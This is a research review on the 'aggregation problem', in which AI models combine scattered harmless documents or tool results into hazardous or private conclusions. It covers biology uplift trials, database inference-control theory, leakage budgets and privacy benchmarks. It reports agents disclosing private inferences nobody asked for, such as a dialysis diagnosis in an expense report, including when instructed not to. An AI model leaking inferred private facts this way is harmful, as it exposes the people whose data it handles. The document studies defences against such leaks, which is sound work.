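The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's. The trial in the last row was the first of these to show a large effect, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. The groups in all of these trials were small enough that a few unusually able participants could have changed the result.

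In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested more people on work that needs only a computer. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems from eight sets of difficult questions and programming tasks. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten participants alternated between using models and using the internet alone, while the other 47 each stayed in one of these two groups.

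Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose between three- and fourfold. On a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Specialists who could search the internet but not use models scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people were not using them as effectively as they could have.

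The gap nearly disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them equipment, materials and goals, but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

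The main outcome was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

That near-tie is less informative than it looks because so few people finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

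The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a more recent planning trial. Novices wrote plans for a hazardous virology project with the help of either Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3, without knowing which one they had. Reflection assessed the plans against 14 features that a workable plan should have. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says that the study was too small for statistical significance. The trial also compared the models only with each other, so it did not measure how much either adds to an internet search.

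### How much of the help is assembly

These trials measured the total help a model gave, which can include recalling facts from its training, finding a document, explaining it, correcting a mistake and combining several documents. None measured the combining separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word does not specify the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. For the aggregation problem, the relevant estimand is the extra help a model gives because the answer is scattered across documents.

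Researchers could estimate how much an assistant helps people combine scattered information by asking four groups whether the Harrow plant in Eastmere will close. Two groups, one with an assistant and one without, can find the board's memo. The other two, again with and without an assistant, can find only the three harmless notices. Suppose the assistant raises correct answers from 70% to 80% when the memo is available, and from 20% to 60% when only the notices are. That is a gain of 10 points when the answer is on a single page and 40 when it is scattered, a difference of 30. Some of those 30 points would come from help with finding the notices. If the researchers gave everyone all three notices at the start, most of the remaining difference would come from help with combining them.

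Zhang and colleagues came close to testing part of this design in a long virology task, where they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, so the models' usual advantage disappeared. The researchers suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of the models' help elsewhere came from finding material.

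I would give this result little weight. The researchers did not give the models the paper, they accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help. Finding one important paper is also a different task from combining several unimportant ones.

Participants' reports do not isolate the effect of assembly either. When Zhang and colleagues asked which kind of help had been most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. The researchers' own analysis of the answers suggested that correcting serious errors mattered more. Someone who receives a clear explanation from a model may not know whether it came from one page, several pages or the model's training.

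The comparison groups show what people can do from public sources without AI. Five of 76 novices completed the central laboratory tasks using only the internet, and novices scored 5.1% on the virology test, where specialists scored 22.2%. These results fit what Frank and Judge Warren had thought about the earlier cases, that public sources are much more useful to a reader who already knows the field.

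That is relevant to the threat from models because a model can supply some of the missing expertise. Most readers can't tell which harmless pages matter, which makes a per-document filter more effective, but that advantage disappears if the model reading the pages can identify them.

### Written facts and practical skill

Even someone who assembles the documents perfectly ends up with only text. Frank made this point in the Livermore briefings when he described the post-war belief that the secret of the atomic bomb could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He thought most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer. Scholars call the missing part tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and working with others and cannot fully write down. If a dangerous project depends mainly on tacit knowledge, withholding a set of documents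 achieves less than it seems to.

The objection is a reason to expect less harm from combining documents, but it applies only when using the conclusion takes practical skill. A supplier who learns that the Eastmere plant will close in June can cancel an order without any training.

The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some support in laboratory biology. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture, the task of keeping living cells healthy. From week two to week eight, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

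In the same trial, however, 55.3% of the people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, as did 68.8% of those with models. Experts had expected it to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. Participants had much more trouble with molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA, largely because written advice did not help them enough with the first step, working out which materials to use. Those with models asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

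Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, they found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge had not been the only barrier, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Better advice would not give anyone manual skill, but it would remove some of the obstacles that stopped people in 2025.

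Models now also help with planning and with working out why an experiment failed, which used to require an experienced colleague. The virology scores from Zhang and colleagues support this, though choosing the right statements on a test is easier than diagnosing a problem at the bench. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, since basic skills may be enough for the simplest kinds.

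Complete novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed, suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues looked for such a difference in their cell culture results and found none, but nearly all their participants were close to the bottom of the range.

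Automation could further reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and its developers did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

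The tacit-knowledge objection was therefore reasonable for the models of 2025, though the best trial had too few successes to establish it firmly. Until someone repeats the laboratory work with the models of late 2026, any judgment about whether the objection holds for them is mostly guesswork. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

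## What theory says about screening collections of facts

An experiment that isolated assembly, or a screen meant to catch it, would need a definition of a hazardous combination. Computer scientists have been writing such definitions since the 1970s, when they realised that people could extract protected facts from a database by asking only permitted questions.

### Three conditions and a depth

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* offers a recent definition for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a calendar or a search engine. Let I be the user's request, O the set of tool results and S some conclusion, such as that the user has a health condition. A case qualifies if it meets three conditions:

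- S is sensitive.
- No single result supports S, even when read with the request: (I, {o}) ⊬ S for every o in O.
- Some set of two or more results does support it: (I, M) ⊢ S for some M ⊆ O with |M| ≥ 2.

Here the symbol ⊢, which normally stands for strict logical proof, means that a language model applying a written rubric judged that the results supported S with high confidence. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdicts in 94% of the cases they checked.

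The definition needs two changes to fit hazardous knowledge. The paper used privacy regulations to define sensitive conclusions, but a search filter can instead apply a test from classification law, treating a conclusion as hazardous if the filter would have blocked a page stating it. The paper also counts only conclusions that the user's task does not require. This restriction must be dropped, because the hazardous conclusion may be what the user is looking for.

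Compositional depth is then the size of the smallest set that supports the conclusion, and the conditions guarantee that it is at least two. (The paper's own version counts only results that the user's task also needs, so it is narrower.)

The depth of a secret depends on what the reader already knows as well as on the documents, so anyone calculating it must first assume what the reader knows. For a supplier who has already heard about the hiring freeze, the depth of the Eastmere closure falls from three to two. If the supplier also has the lease listing, the freight notice alone is enough, and the definition no longer applies.

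### Counting the combinations

Fifty documents contain 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 2,118,760 sets of five. A million documents, a tiny part of the web, contain about 500 billion pairs and 167 million billion triples. A system that checked a million sets a second would take about six days to check the pairs and 5,300 years to check the triples. Each new page would add another million pairs and 500 billion triples.

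Clearing a corpus in advance by checking every combination is therefore infeasible, even for a secret as shallow as the Eastmere closure. A developer could take shortcuts, such as comparing only documents that mention the same address, or starting from a named secret and searching backwards for facts that lead to it. Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville tried searching backwards in databases in the early 1990s, but their prototype missed some genuine inferences. This method also requires the developer to know the secret, which is harder when the worry is a conclusion nobody has drawn yet.

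A context-level screen avoids the search because it checks only documents that a model has already brought together. If three of fifty retrieved documents reveal a closure, the full set reveals it too, so the screen has to make only one judgment, on the whole context. That judgment may be difficult, because the screen has to pick out three notices from among 47 irrelevant pages and combine them to infer the closure.

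Judging the whole collection at once can also go wrong when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a fourth page reports that Harrow has just ordered new equipment for Eastmere, and that such news is ten times as likely if the plant is staying open as if it is closing. The chance of closure falls from 90% to 48%, and the screen lets the context through. That estimate is correct for someone who believes all four pages, but a supplier who knows that Harrow cancelled the order can disregard the fourth page and still put the chance of closure at 90%.

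Finding out which documents are responsible takes many more judgments. One method is to remove the documents one by one, judging the remainder each time and putting a document back only if the conclusion fails without it. If extra documents never weaken the case, this takes at most fifty further judgments and leaves a set in which every document is needed. There may be a smaller set, but trying every pair and triple to find it could take 20,825 judgments. There may also be several sets. If two hauliers posted equivalent notices, blocking one would leave the supplier with the other. An operator needs to identify the responsible documents in order to withhold one, but not to delete a sentence about the closure from the draft answer.

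### Aggregation and inference in databases

Much of this is familiar from research on multilevel databases, which hold records at several levels of secrecy and show users only the ones they are cleared to see. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed the field for the US National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report* (1996).

Database researchers distinguished "inference", in which a user deduces a secret from permitted data, from "aggregation", in which somebody has explicitly classified a collection at a higher level than its items. The Eastmere case would count as inference through what researchers at SRI International called a probabilistic channel, where permitted data raise the likelihood of a secret above an acceptable limit. The boundary was never firm, and one project concluded that aggregation was a special case of inference. The aggregation problem in AI retrieval includes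 both inference and aggregation in this narrow sense.

Dorothy Denning in turn divided aggregation into two kinds, now called data association and cardinal aggregation. In data association, the secret is a link between different sorts of data. For example, a company may let anyone see a list of its employees or a list of its salaries, but restrict who sees which salary belongs to whom. Denning and Teresa Lunt both proposed storing the link in a separate table with tighter access, and according to Ashby and colleagues this works. It works because the database designer decides where the link is stored. On the web, publishers make that decision, and both the property agent and the haulier had good reason to print the address on Mill Road.

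Cardinal aggregation, Thomas Hinke's term, involves many items of the same sort. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Researchers had found no general solution, and some thought such rules unsound in principle. Part of the difficulty is that the rule does not specify the secret. It might be the size of the agency, the size of one office or the names of people with special skills, and each would require a different limit on how many entries a user may see. Similarly, restricting a list of the Army's combat units may not hide its fighting strength, because a reader might be able to estimate it from the communications units.

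A filter that allowed at most ten pages on a dangerous subject could let through three that combine into hazardous knowledge. It could also block further pages needlessly when the first ten all repeat one another.

T. Y. Lin studied which items to withhold once somebody has identified the sensitive sets. Lin's "simple aggregate" is a set that is more sensitive than its individual items and contains no smaller set with this property. Suppose there are four such sets, ABC, ACF, DFYZ and EFGH, where each letter is an item. Withholding A and F leaves all four incomplete, as does withholding C and F, so the owner can choose the pair that readers will miss less. With thousands of overlapping sets, the choice becomes a hard computing problem. Su proved that a related problem, blocking certain inferences while keeping as much data available as possible, is NP-complete, which means no known method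 is fast on every large case.

Proving that a set of facts is harmless is harder still in principle. For most formal systems of reasoning, a procedure can eventually confirm that a conclusion follows from some facts, but it may run forever if the conclusion does not follow, so it may never clear a harmless set. This matters less for a practical screen, which needs to catch only the conclusions that a person or model could plausibly reach.

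Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that users reason only from what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues point out that real adversaries also use specialist knowledge and common sense. A context-level screen cannot account for this outside knowledge either. Classifying the missing information does not solve the problem if it is already public.

### Query auditing and what a refusal reveals

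The aggregation problem occurs in statistical databases, which publish totals and averages while protecting individuals' data. Denning and Schlorer explained in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that statistics retain traces of the records behind them, so a user who correlates enough statistics can recover one person's data. For example, if a department's ten salaries total £500,000 and the nine that exclude the head's total £420,000, a user can work out that the head earns £80,000, which neither total alone reveals. According to *Secure Databases* (1979), even sophisticated access controls of the time had "no notion of a history of information already given out".

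Query auditing supplies that history. The system records each user's questions and answers, and before answering a new question it checks whether the answer would reveal something protected when combined with the old ones. Session-level screening applies the same idea to retrieval. The LOCK Data Views project built this kind of auditing into a military database in about 1990. It tracked which files less-cleared users had drawn on, and restricted the next result once they had enough information to compromise a secret. Ashby and colleagues warned that such auditing might be too cumbersome to use in practice and would catch only limited kinds of inference. Operators would also have to decide how long to keep the histories, and users could defeat the system by dividing the questions among themselves.

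In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) proposed a more exact way to track what each user has seen. The owner names each secret and limits how much of it any user may see. The system tracks which records a user has received, so asking for the same record twice does not count twice. The limit also covers equivalent descriptions of the secret. For example, if everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a limit on the building's staff list also applies to the division's. The method handled only single-table databases and fairly simple queries. Web pages are harder because no table lists which pages are equivalent.

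Even a complete record of a user's past queries does not solve the problem, because a refusal can also reveal information. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, gives an example that works roughly as follows. Three employees receive bonuses, and a user learns that they total £15,000. The user then asks for the largest bonus. If it is more than £5,000, the auditor answers, because the user can't tell who received it and so can't work out anyone's bonus. If it is exactly £5,000, the auditor refuses, because the answer would reveal that all three bonuses are £5,000. A user who understands this rule learns all three bonuses from the refusal.

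The same thing can happen with a search assistant. Suppose its screen refuses to discuss 90% of the plants that are going to close (its recall) and 2% of the others (its false-positive rate). A refusal is then 45 times as likely for a closing plant as for any other, and it raises the estimated chance of closure from 1% to 31%, more than any one of the three Eastmere notices does alone. Refusals reveal more as the screen becomes more accurate. If the developer reduces the false-positive rate to 0.1%, a refusal raises the estimated chance to 90%, the same as all three notices together.

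The managers of Livermore's bomb-design experiment made the physicists and their committee communicate in writing to guard against a similar leak. For technical subjects, the greater risk is that a refusal confirms a particular guess. A refusal can also reveal that a topic is dangerous, but people usually know that already.

One remedy is simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to refuse without using the true answer to the new question. It checks every set of data consistent with the answers so far, and refuses if answering could reveal protected information in any of them. The user could have made the same calculation, so they learn nothing new about the data from a refusal. But the auditor must then refuse to disclose the largest bonus, whatever the bonuses are. An assistant following this rule would refuse to discuss the possible closure of any plant, including the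 99 in 100 that are staying open.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes a less drastic remedy, in which the auditor works out what each refusal has revealed and takes that into account when auditing the next question. Silently leaving out the sensitive part may be no safer than refusing. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* deals with databases in which users can infer the omitted data from what remains, and aims for "full deniability", a stricter standard than preventing exact reconstruction.

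### Measuring a leak

So far a conclusion has been either revealed or not. Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a graded measure in 1986, based on the share of a reader's uncertainty about y that learning x removes:

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

H(y) is the information-theoretic uncertainty about y, and Hₓ(y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader knows x. The result runs from 0, when x reveals nothing about y, to 1, when x fully determines y. Denning and Morgenstern saw two serious drawbacks. Hₓ(y) is difficult or impossible to determine in practice, and the measure ignores the effort of drawing the inference. For example, an encrypted message usually determines the original text, since one could try every key, but that does not make the text readable.

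Uncertainty can also be misleading when a secret is improbable, because it can rise as a reader gets closer to the truth. A reader who gives the Eastmere closure a 1% chance is very sure of the wrong answer, with an uncertainty of only 0.08 bits. After reading all three notices, the reader gives it a 90% chance, and the uncertainty rises to 0.47 bits.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, avoided this by measuring belief in the harmful answer alone. They were concerned with "inferential adversaries", people who learn a protected answer from replies that are each acceptable. If p₀ is the person's belief in the harmful answer beforehand and p₁ the belief afterwards, then

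leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Someone guessing at a question with four options starts with a probability of 0.25. If the replies raise that to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log 3.6, or about 1.15 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The formula multiplies by p₁ because the ratio alone would treat a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as equal to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With the factor, the larger rise scores 1.98 and the smaller one 0.02.

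Applied to the Eastmere notices, for a reader who starts at 1%, the measure gives these results:

| What the reader sees | Belief afterwards | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Lease listing only | 11% | 0.26 |
| Hiring freeze only | 5% | 0.08 |
| Freight notice only | 13% | 0.34 |
| All three | 90% | 4.05 |

The three separate figures total less than 0.7, about a sixth of the leakage from the whole set. A per-document filter would therefore badly underestimate the combination even if it scored leakage instead of hazard.

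Glukhov and colleagues also ran an experiment, in which acceptable replies from a filtered model raised another model's confidence in protected answers.

### A leakage budget

A developer who wants a guarantee has to set limits before knowing what the replies will be. Glukhov and colleagues therefore work with expected leakage, the average over the possible replies. They call a defence an information censorship mechanism if expected leakage stays within a budget ε for every question a user might ask and every starting belief in some specified collection. For k interactions they give this bound:

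total expected leakage ≤ kε + D

The first term is the budget for one interaction multiplied by the number of interactions. The dependency term, D, measures how much the replies reveal about one another once the protected answer is fixed. It is zero if the protected answer completely determines the replies or if the replies are independent given that answer.

D matters most for the aggregation problem. Suppose one web page gives a locker code with a random number added to it, and another page gives the random number. Each page alone reveals nothing about the code, so ε, and therefore kε, could be zero. Together they reveal the code completely, and the entire leak is in D. A defence that limits each reply separately does not limit D, and the developer would have to examine replies together to estimate it.

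To show what meeting a budget might involve, Glukhov and colleagues adapted randomised response, a technique that survey researchers use to protect people who answer embarrassing questions. The mechanism returns the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The permitted value is

t = ε / (worst-case expected leakage from one full reply)

or 1 if that is smaller. Chance decides which replies go missing, so a blank reveals nothing, which also deals with the problem of informative refusals.

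Suppose the developer allows a total leak of 0.1 nats over ten interactions, and a full reply could leak as much as 0.5 nats. If D is zero, each interaction gets a budget of 0.01 nats, and t is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%, so the assistant answers one question in fifty. Spreading the same 0.1 nats over a hundred interactions reduces that to one in five hundred. If blank replies are worthless to users, the assistant keeps 2% of its original usefulness in the ten-interaction case.

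No one would use such an assistant, but 2% is the price of one crude mechanism, which treats a question about the weather in the same way as a question about Harrow. The researchers' more general theorem covers every mechanism that meets the budget, and limits what an honest user can learn from a reply:

user's information gain ≤ ε + min [ H(user's question | harmful question) + permissible information ]

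The H term measures how uncertain someone who already knew the answer to the harmful question would still be about the honest user's question. "Permissible information" is whatever the reply reveals about harmless answers to the harmful question. The minimum is taken over harmful questions and starting beliefs, which gives the tightest limit.

Knowing Harrow's plans would not help answer a request for a soup recipe, so H is large and the theorem hardly restricts the reply. But if a supplier asks whether Harrow will still be buying parts for Eastmere in July, the closure nearly settles the answer. H is then close to zero, and the assistant can tell the supplier little beyond ε unless it supplies evidence that the plant will stay open. The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than the 2% figure might suggest. Some loss is unavoidable where honest and harmful questions overlap, and the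 total loss depends on how often they do.

### What the guarantee assumes

The developer must be able to list the harmful questions and answers. This is fairly easy for plant closures, but a list of scientific hazards detailed enough to use in calculations would itself be dangerous, much like the Livermore bibliography that the Department of Energy still withholds. The list would also omit any undiscovered hazards. The database researchers similarly insisted that owners identify what they are protecting before they write a rule about collections.

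The guarantee also depends on which starting beliefs the developer includes. Expected leakage can be misleadingly small when the secret is improbable. For a reader whose starting belief is 1%, an assistant that announced every closure would have an expected leakage of only 0.046 nats, less than half of the 0.1 budget, because 99 times in a hundred there is no closure to announce. Including readers with middling beliefs fixes this, since for them the same announcements leak up to 0.37 nats on average. But the developer must then design for the most vulnerable case, like the FOIA official who assumes the best-informed reader, and every user gets fewer answers.

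An average can also hide individual failures. When randomised response returns a reply, it returns the full reply. If each question has a 2% chance of getting a reply, the chance of getting at least one in ten questions is 18%.

The 2% figure also results from the mechanism having no memory. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a user can open separate conversations, so the defence cannot rely on knowing what came before and has to ration every reply as if it might be part of a harmful series. A screen with a reliable history could use the budget only when a question required it. Someone who asked ten questions unrelated to any secret would use none of it and get ten answers, whereas randomised response would give an average of 0.2. This is a strong theoretical argument for session-level screening, although it fails when users can open new accounts or divide the questions among several people.

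The bound needs a correction. It fails, for example, when a reader who is already 95% sure that the plant will close asks two questions, each of which gets a "yes" half the time if the plant is closing and never otherwise. The replies are independent given whether the plant is closing, so D is zero. One reply has an expected leakage of 0.0012 nats, so the bound limits two replies to 0.0024, but together they leak 0.0034. The last step of the published proof is valid for a measure that counts information about every answer, but the paper's measure counts only information about harmful answers. The amounts in this example are tiny. A developer who wanted a sound guarantee could budget for all information about the harmful question, but that would also restrict evidence that the plant is staying open.

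The theory's hardest assumption to defend for AI retrieval is that combining facts takes no effort. The theory implies that processing a set of replies cannot increase what they reveal. So if a model reads the three notices and writes "the plant will probably close," it leaks nothing to an ideal reasoner beyond what the notices already revealed. But a real supplier might have read all three without drawing that conclusion. The leakage formula can capture this difference if p₀ and p₁ are the beliefs of an actual person or model, as they were in the researchers' experiment, but then the numbers have to come from testing that person or model.

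## Experiments in which models combine harmless tool results

Researchers have tested whether models combine facts in this way, mostly to study privacy. The most direct test is TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 cases in which an AI agent uses several tools to do an ordinary task. It comes from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, which Qiao and colleagues posted in December 2025 and later revised. Each case meets the paper's three formal conditions, so a private conclusion follows from two or more tool results together but not from any one of them.

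### Building a case backwards

The researchers identified 356 kinds of private conclusion from 65 laws, regulations and policy documents. These covered people's identity, health, finances and behaviour, as well as confidential business matters. For each case, the researchers chose a conclusion and a known way of reaching it from fragments, such as linking two records that share a reference number. They put each fragment into a realistic tool result, next to information that the task needed. Finally, they wrote a user request that would give the agent a reason to use those tools without asking for the private conclusion.

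Expense reports are one of the benchmark's twelve task families. In an invented example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a monthly expense report for the finance department. The card statement shows parking charges at Weir Street on four Thursdays. The assistant looks up the car park to see whether a client is nearby, and finds that it serves only patients of a dialysis centre. Neither result contains information about the employee's health, but together they suggest that the employee is having dialysis. A good report omits the four charges as personal. A report that explains the omission by mentioning dialysis appointments does the task equally well, but it also discloses the illness to the finance department.

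Every TOP-Bench case gives the agent six tools. Two to five of them each return a necessary fragment, with 250 cases for each number, and the rest return irrelevant material. The agent chooses tools based on their descriptions, reads the results, and writes an answer. Before admitting a case, the researchers used a model to check that it met the three conditions. They also required that an agent be able to finish the task without revealing the conclusion.

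### How often the conclusion came out

Across six models, agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed 88.6% of the private conclusions. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and two sizes of Qwen3, all with reasoning modes switched off. A judging model compared each final answer with the private conclusion and counted a disclosure if the answer stated or clearly implied that conclusion. A second model reviewed the verdicts.

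Disclosure rose with compositional depth, from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two items to about 91% for three or four and 93.4% for five. The agents chose the right tools about equally often at every depth and never had more than six results to read, which may explain why having more fragments to collect didn't lower disclosure. The cases also differed between depths, so the deeper ones may have contained more text pointing towards the conclusion. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers would have to test the same secret divided into two pieces and then into five.

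When Qiao and colleagues reran four of the models with reasoning enabled, the models still disclosed the conclusion in 81.4% of final answers. The conclusion also appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning traces, the text a model produces before it answers, so a developer who stores those traces would also store many of the conclusions.

In one published case, an agent has to write a note confirming that two records concern the same support request. One tool result shows that a coded marker appears in a record, and the other gives the code's meaning but doesn't indicate whether it appears anywhere. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B each read both results. GPT-5.4 confirmed the match without explaining the code, but Qwen3-32B repeated the code's meaning, which revealed what kind of network data the person's record contained.

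Qwen3-32B may have done very little inference here, because most of the revealing phrase was already in one of the results. The disclosure rate measures whether a conclusion appears in the answer, and the model may have largely copied some of those conclusions. The researchers built a separate set of 500 cases whose tool results share less wording with the conclusions and give more indirect evidence. Qwen3-32B disclosed 78.4% of the conclusions in that set, compared with 88.7% in the main one. Shared wording may therefore explain some of the disclosure, but most of it remained in the separate set.

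The rate depends heavily on how researchers construct the cases. In an earlier version of the study, with 300 cases and an older group of models, the agents stated the conclusion in only 31.0% of final answers. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often agents reveal such conclusions in ordinary use, but both versions show models revealing combined information that nobody asked for.

### Instructions and further training

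The researchers tested three instructions added to the agents' prompts. One told the agent to report only what the task required, another to share only what suited the recipient and purpose, and the third to follow privacy law and policy. Without these instructions, the models averaged 20.4 on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines task completion with avoiding disclosure. The instructions added about 3.4 points. In the best result with an added instruction, the agent still disclosed 69.8% of the conclusions.

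Further training worked better than prompts. In a method called TOP-Align, the researchers first trained a model on 1,500 answers that completed the task without revealing the conclusion, then on 1,800 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed. Many of the flawed answers revealed the conclusion, but 386 refused a task that the agent could have done safely, so the training also discouraged needless refusals. On the separate set of 500 cases, the share of conclusions the model disclosed fell from 78.4% to 64.8%. The combined score rose by 16.2 points, compared with an average of 5.0 for the prompts on the same cases.

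A stricter prompt in the earlier version forbade the agent to connect results from different tools. Overall leakage fell from 62.1% to 25.1%, but task completion also fell, from 98.1% to 85.5%. The drop in leakage may be smaller than it looks, because the figure included cases in which a model, when asked afterwards, agreed that the private conclusion followed from the evidence. A model told not to connect results might just decline to agree.

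### Why silence is different from not having the pieces

All of these remedies act on a model that has already read the pieces. Even if the model never states the conclusion, the conclusion can influence the rest of its answer.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with newer models. An assistant with access to a user's stored records wrote routine messages, such as hotel bookings and replies to dinner invitations. The records revealed one sensitive fact, such as an illness or a religion, that the assistant did not need to accommodate to complete the task. Another model then read only the outgoing message and had up to three guesses about the sender. For example, a request for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast suggests diabetes without mentioning it.

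When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the reader still inferred it in 16.2% to 25.2%. These figures exclude the correct guesses the reader made in control runs, where the assistant had the same user's records without the sensitive ones. They are worst-case figures because Huang, Fu and colleagues generated five messages per case and counted the case if any of them revealed the fact.

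Most of the sensitive records named the condition, so the assistants often had nothing to combine. But when the researchers removed the condition's name and left only evidence, such as a list of medical supplies, the reader inferred the condition from GPT-6.1 Sol's messages about as often as before (25.3% of cases, compared with 25.2%).

The same thing could happen with the Eastmere closure. A search assistant that has read all three notices and been told never to mention unannounced closures might still advise the supplier to find another customer by July. The supplier would learn nearly as much from that advice as from a direct statement. Without the freight notice, the assistant could infer only a 38% chance of closure from the other two, and would have much less reason to give the advice.

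Keeping pieces out of the context is therefore a stronger protection, but a developer must work out which pieces to remove. Limiting each tool's access is not enough to solve this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an assistant with permission to read a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these sources discloses on its own. Removing whole results would also have spoiled many TOP-Bench tasks, because each fragment came with information the agent needed.

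A developer can sometimes remove only the excess detail. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) put a filter between a user's data and the assistant. It reduced a home address to "departing from the Paris area", and a list of medicines to a food allergy when only the meals mattered. A second filter converted incoming messages into fixed fields, such as price and dates, so that an outside agent could not use persuasive language. With both filters, attempts to extract private data from GPT-5 succeeded 10% of the time, down from 84%, with little or no loss in the quality of its work.

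Those attempts came from agents that deliberately asked for private details, so the experiment did not test combinations of harmless details. The approach also suits narrow tasks better than research. A travel assistant needs only certain facts about its user, whereas a search assistant is useful because it reads pages whose contents nobody specified in advance. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that their second filter could not work for a general search engine.

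### Information split among several agents

Dividing information among several agents may not help if a user can question them all. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios of this kind. In one scenario, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has their purchase records, and the third has insurance claims. By questioning all three, an outsider can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he is privately worried about his heart.

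In these experiments, an agent running on Qwen3-32B questioned other agents. Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for, to find out what would leak if planning was not an obstacle. They paired sensitive conclusions with harmless ones that also required several agents' help, to measure how much useful work each defence prevented.

In the simplest defence, each agent reasoned step by step about a question using only its own data. Other versions added a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions. A "theory of mind" defence also had the agent estimate what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out. The last two defences put each question to a vote, either by one agent voting several times or by several agents that shared their histories, and one vote was enough to block an answer. The table gives the percentage of sensitive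 conclusions that the questioner failed to reach, followed by the percentage of harmless ones that it reached.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| With list and question history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent, several votes | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
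| Several agents voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning gave no real protection with Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, the two percentages add up to 100, so the questioner reached sensitive conclusions as often as harmless ones. The questioner's failures were probably ordinary mistakes and misunderstandings.

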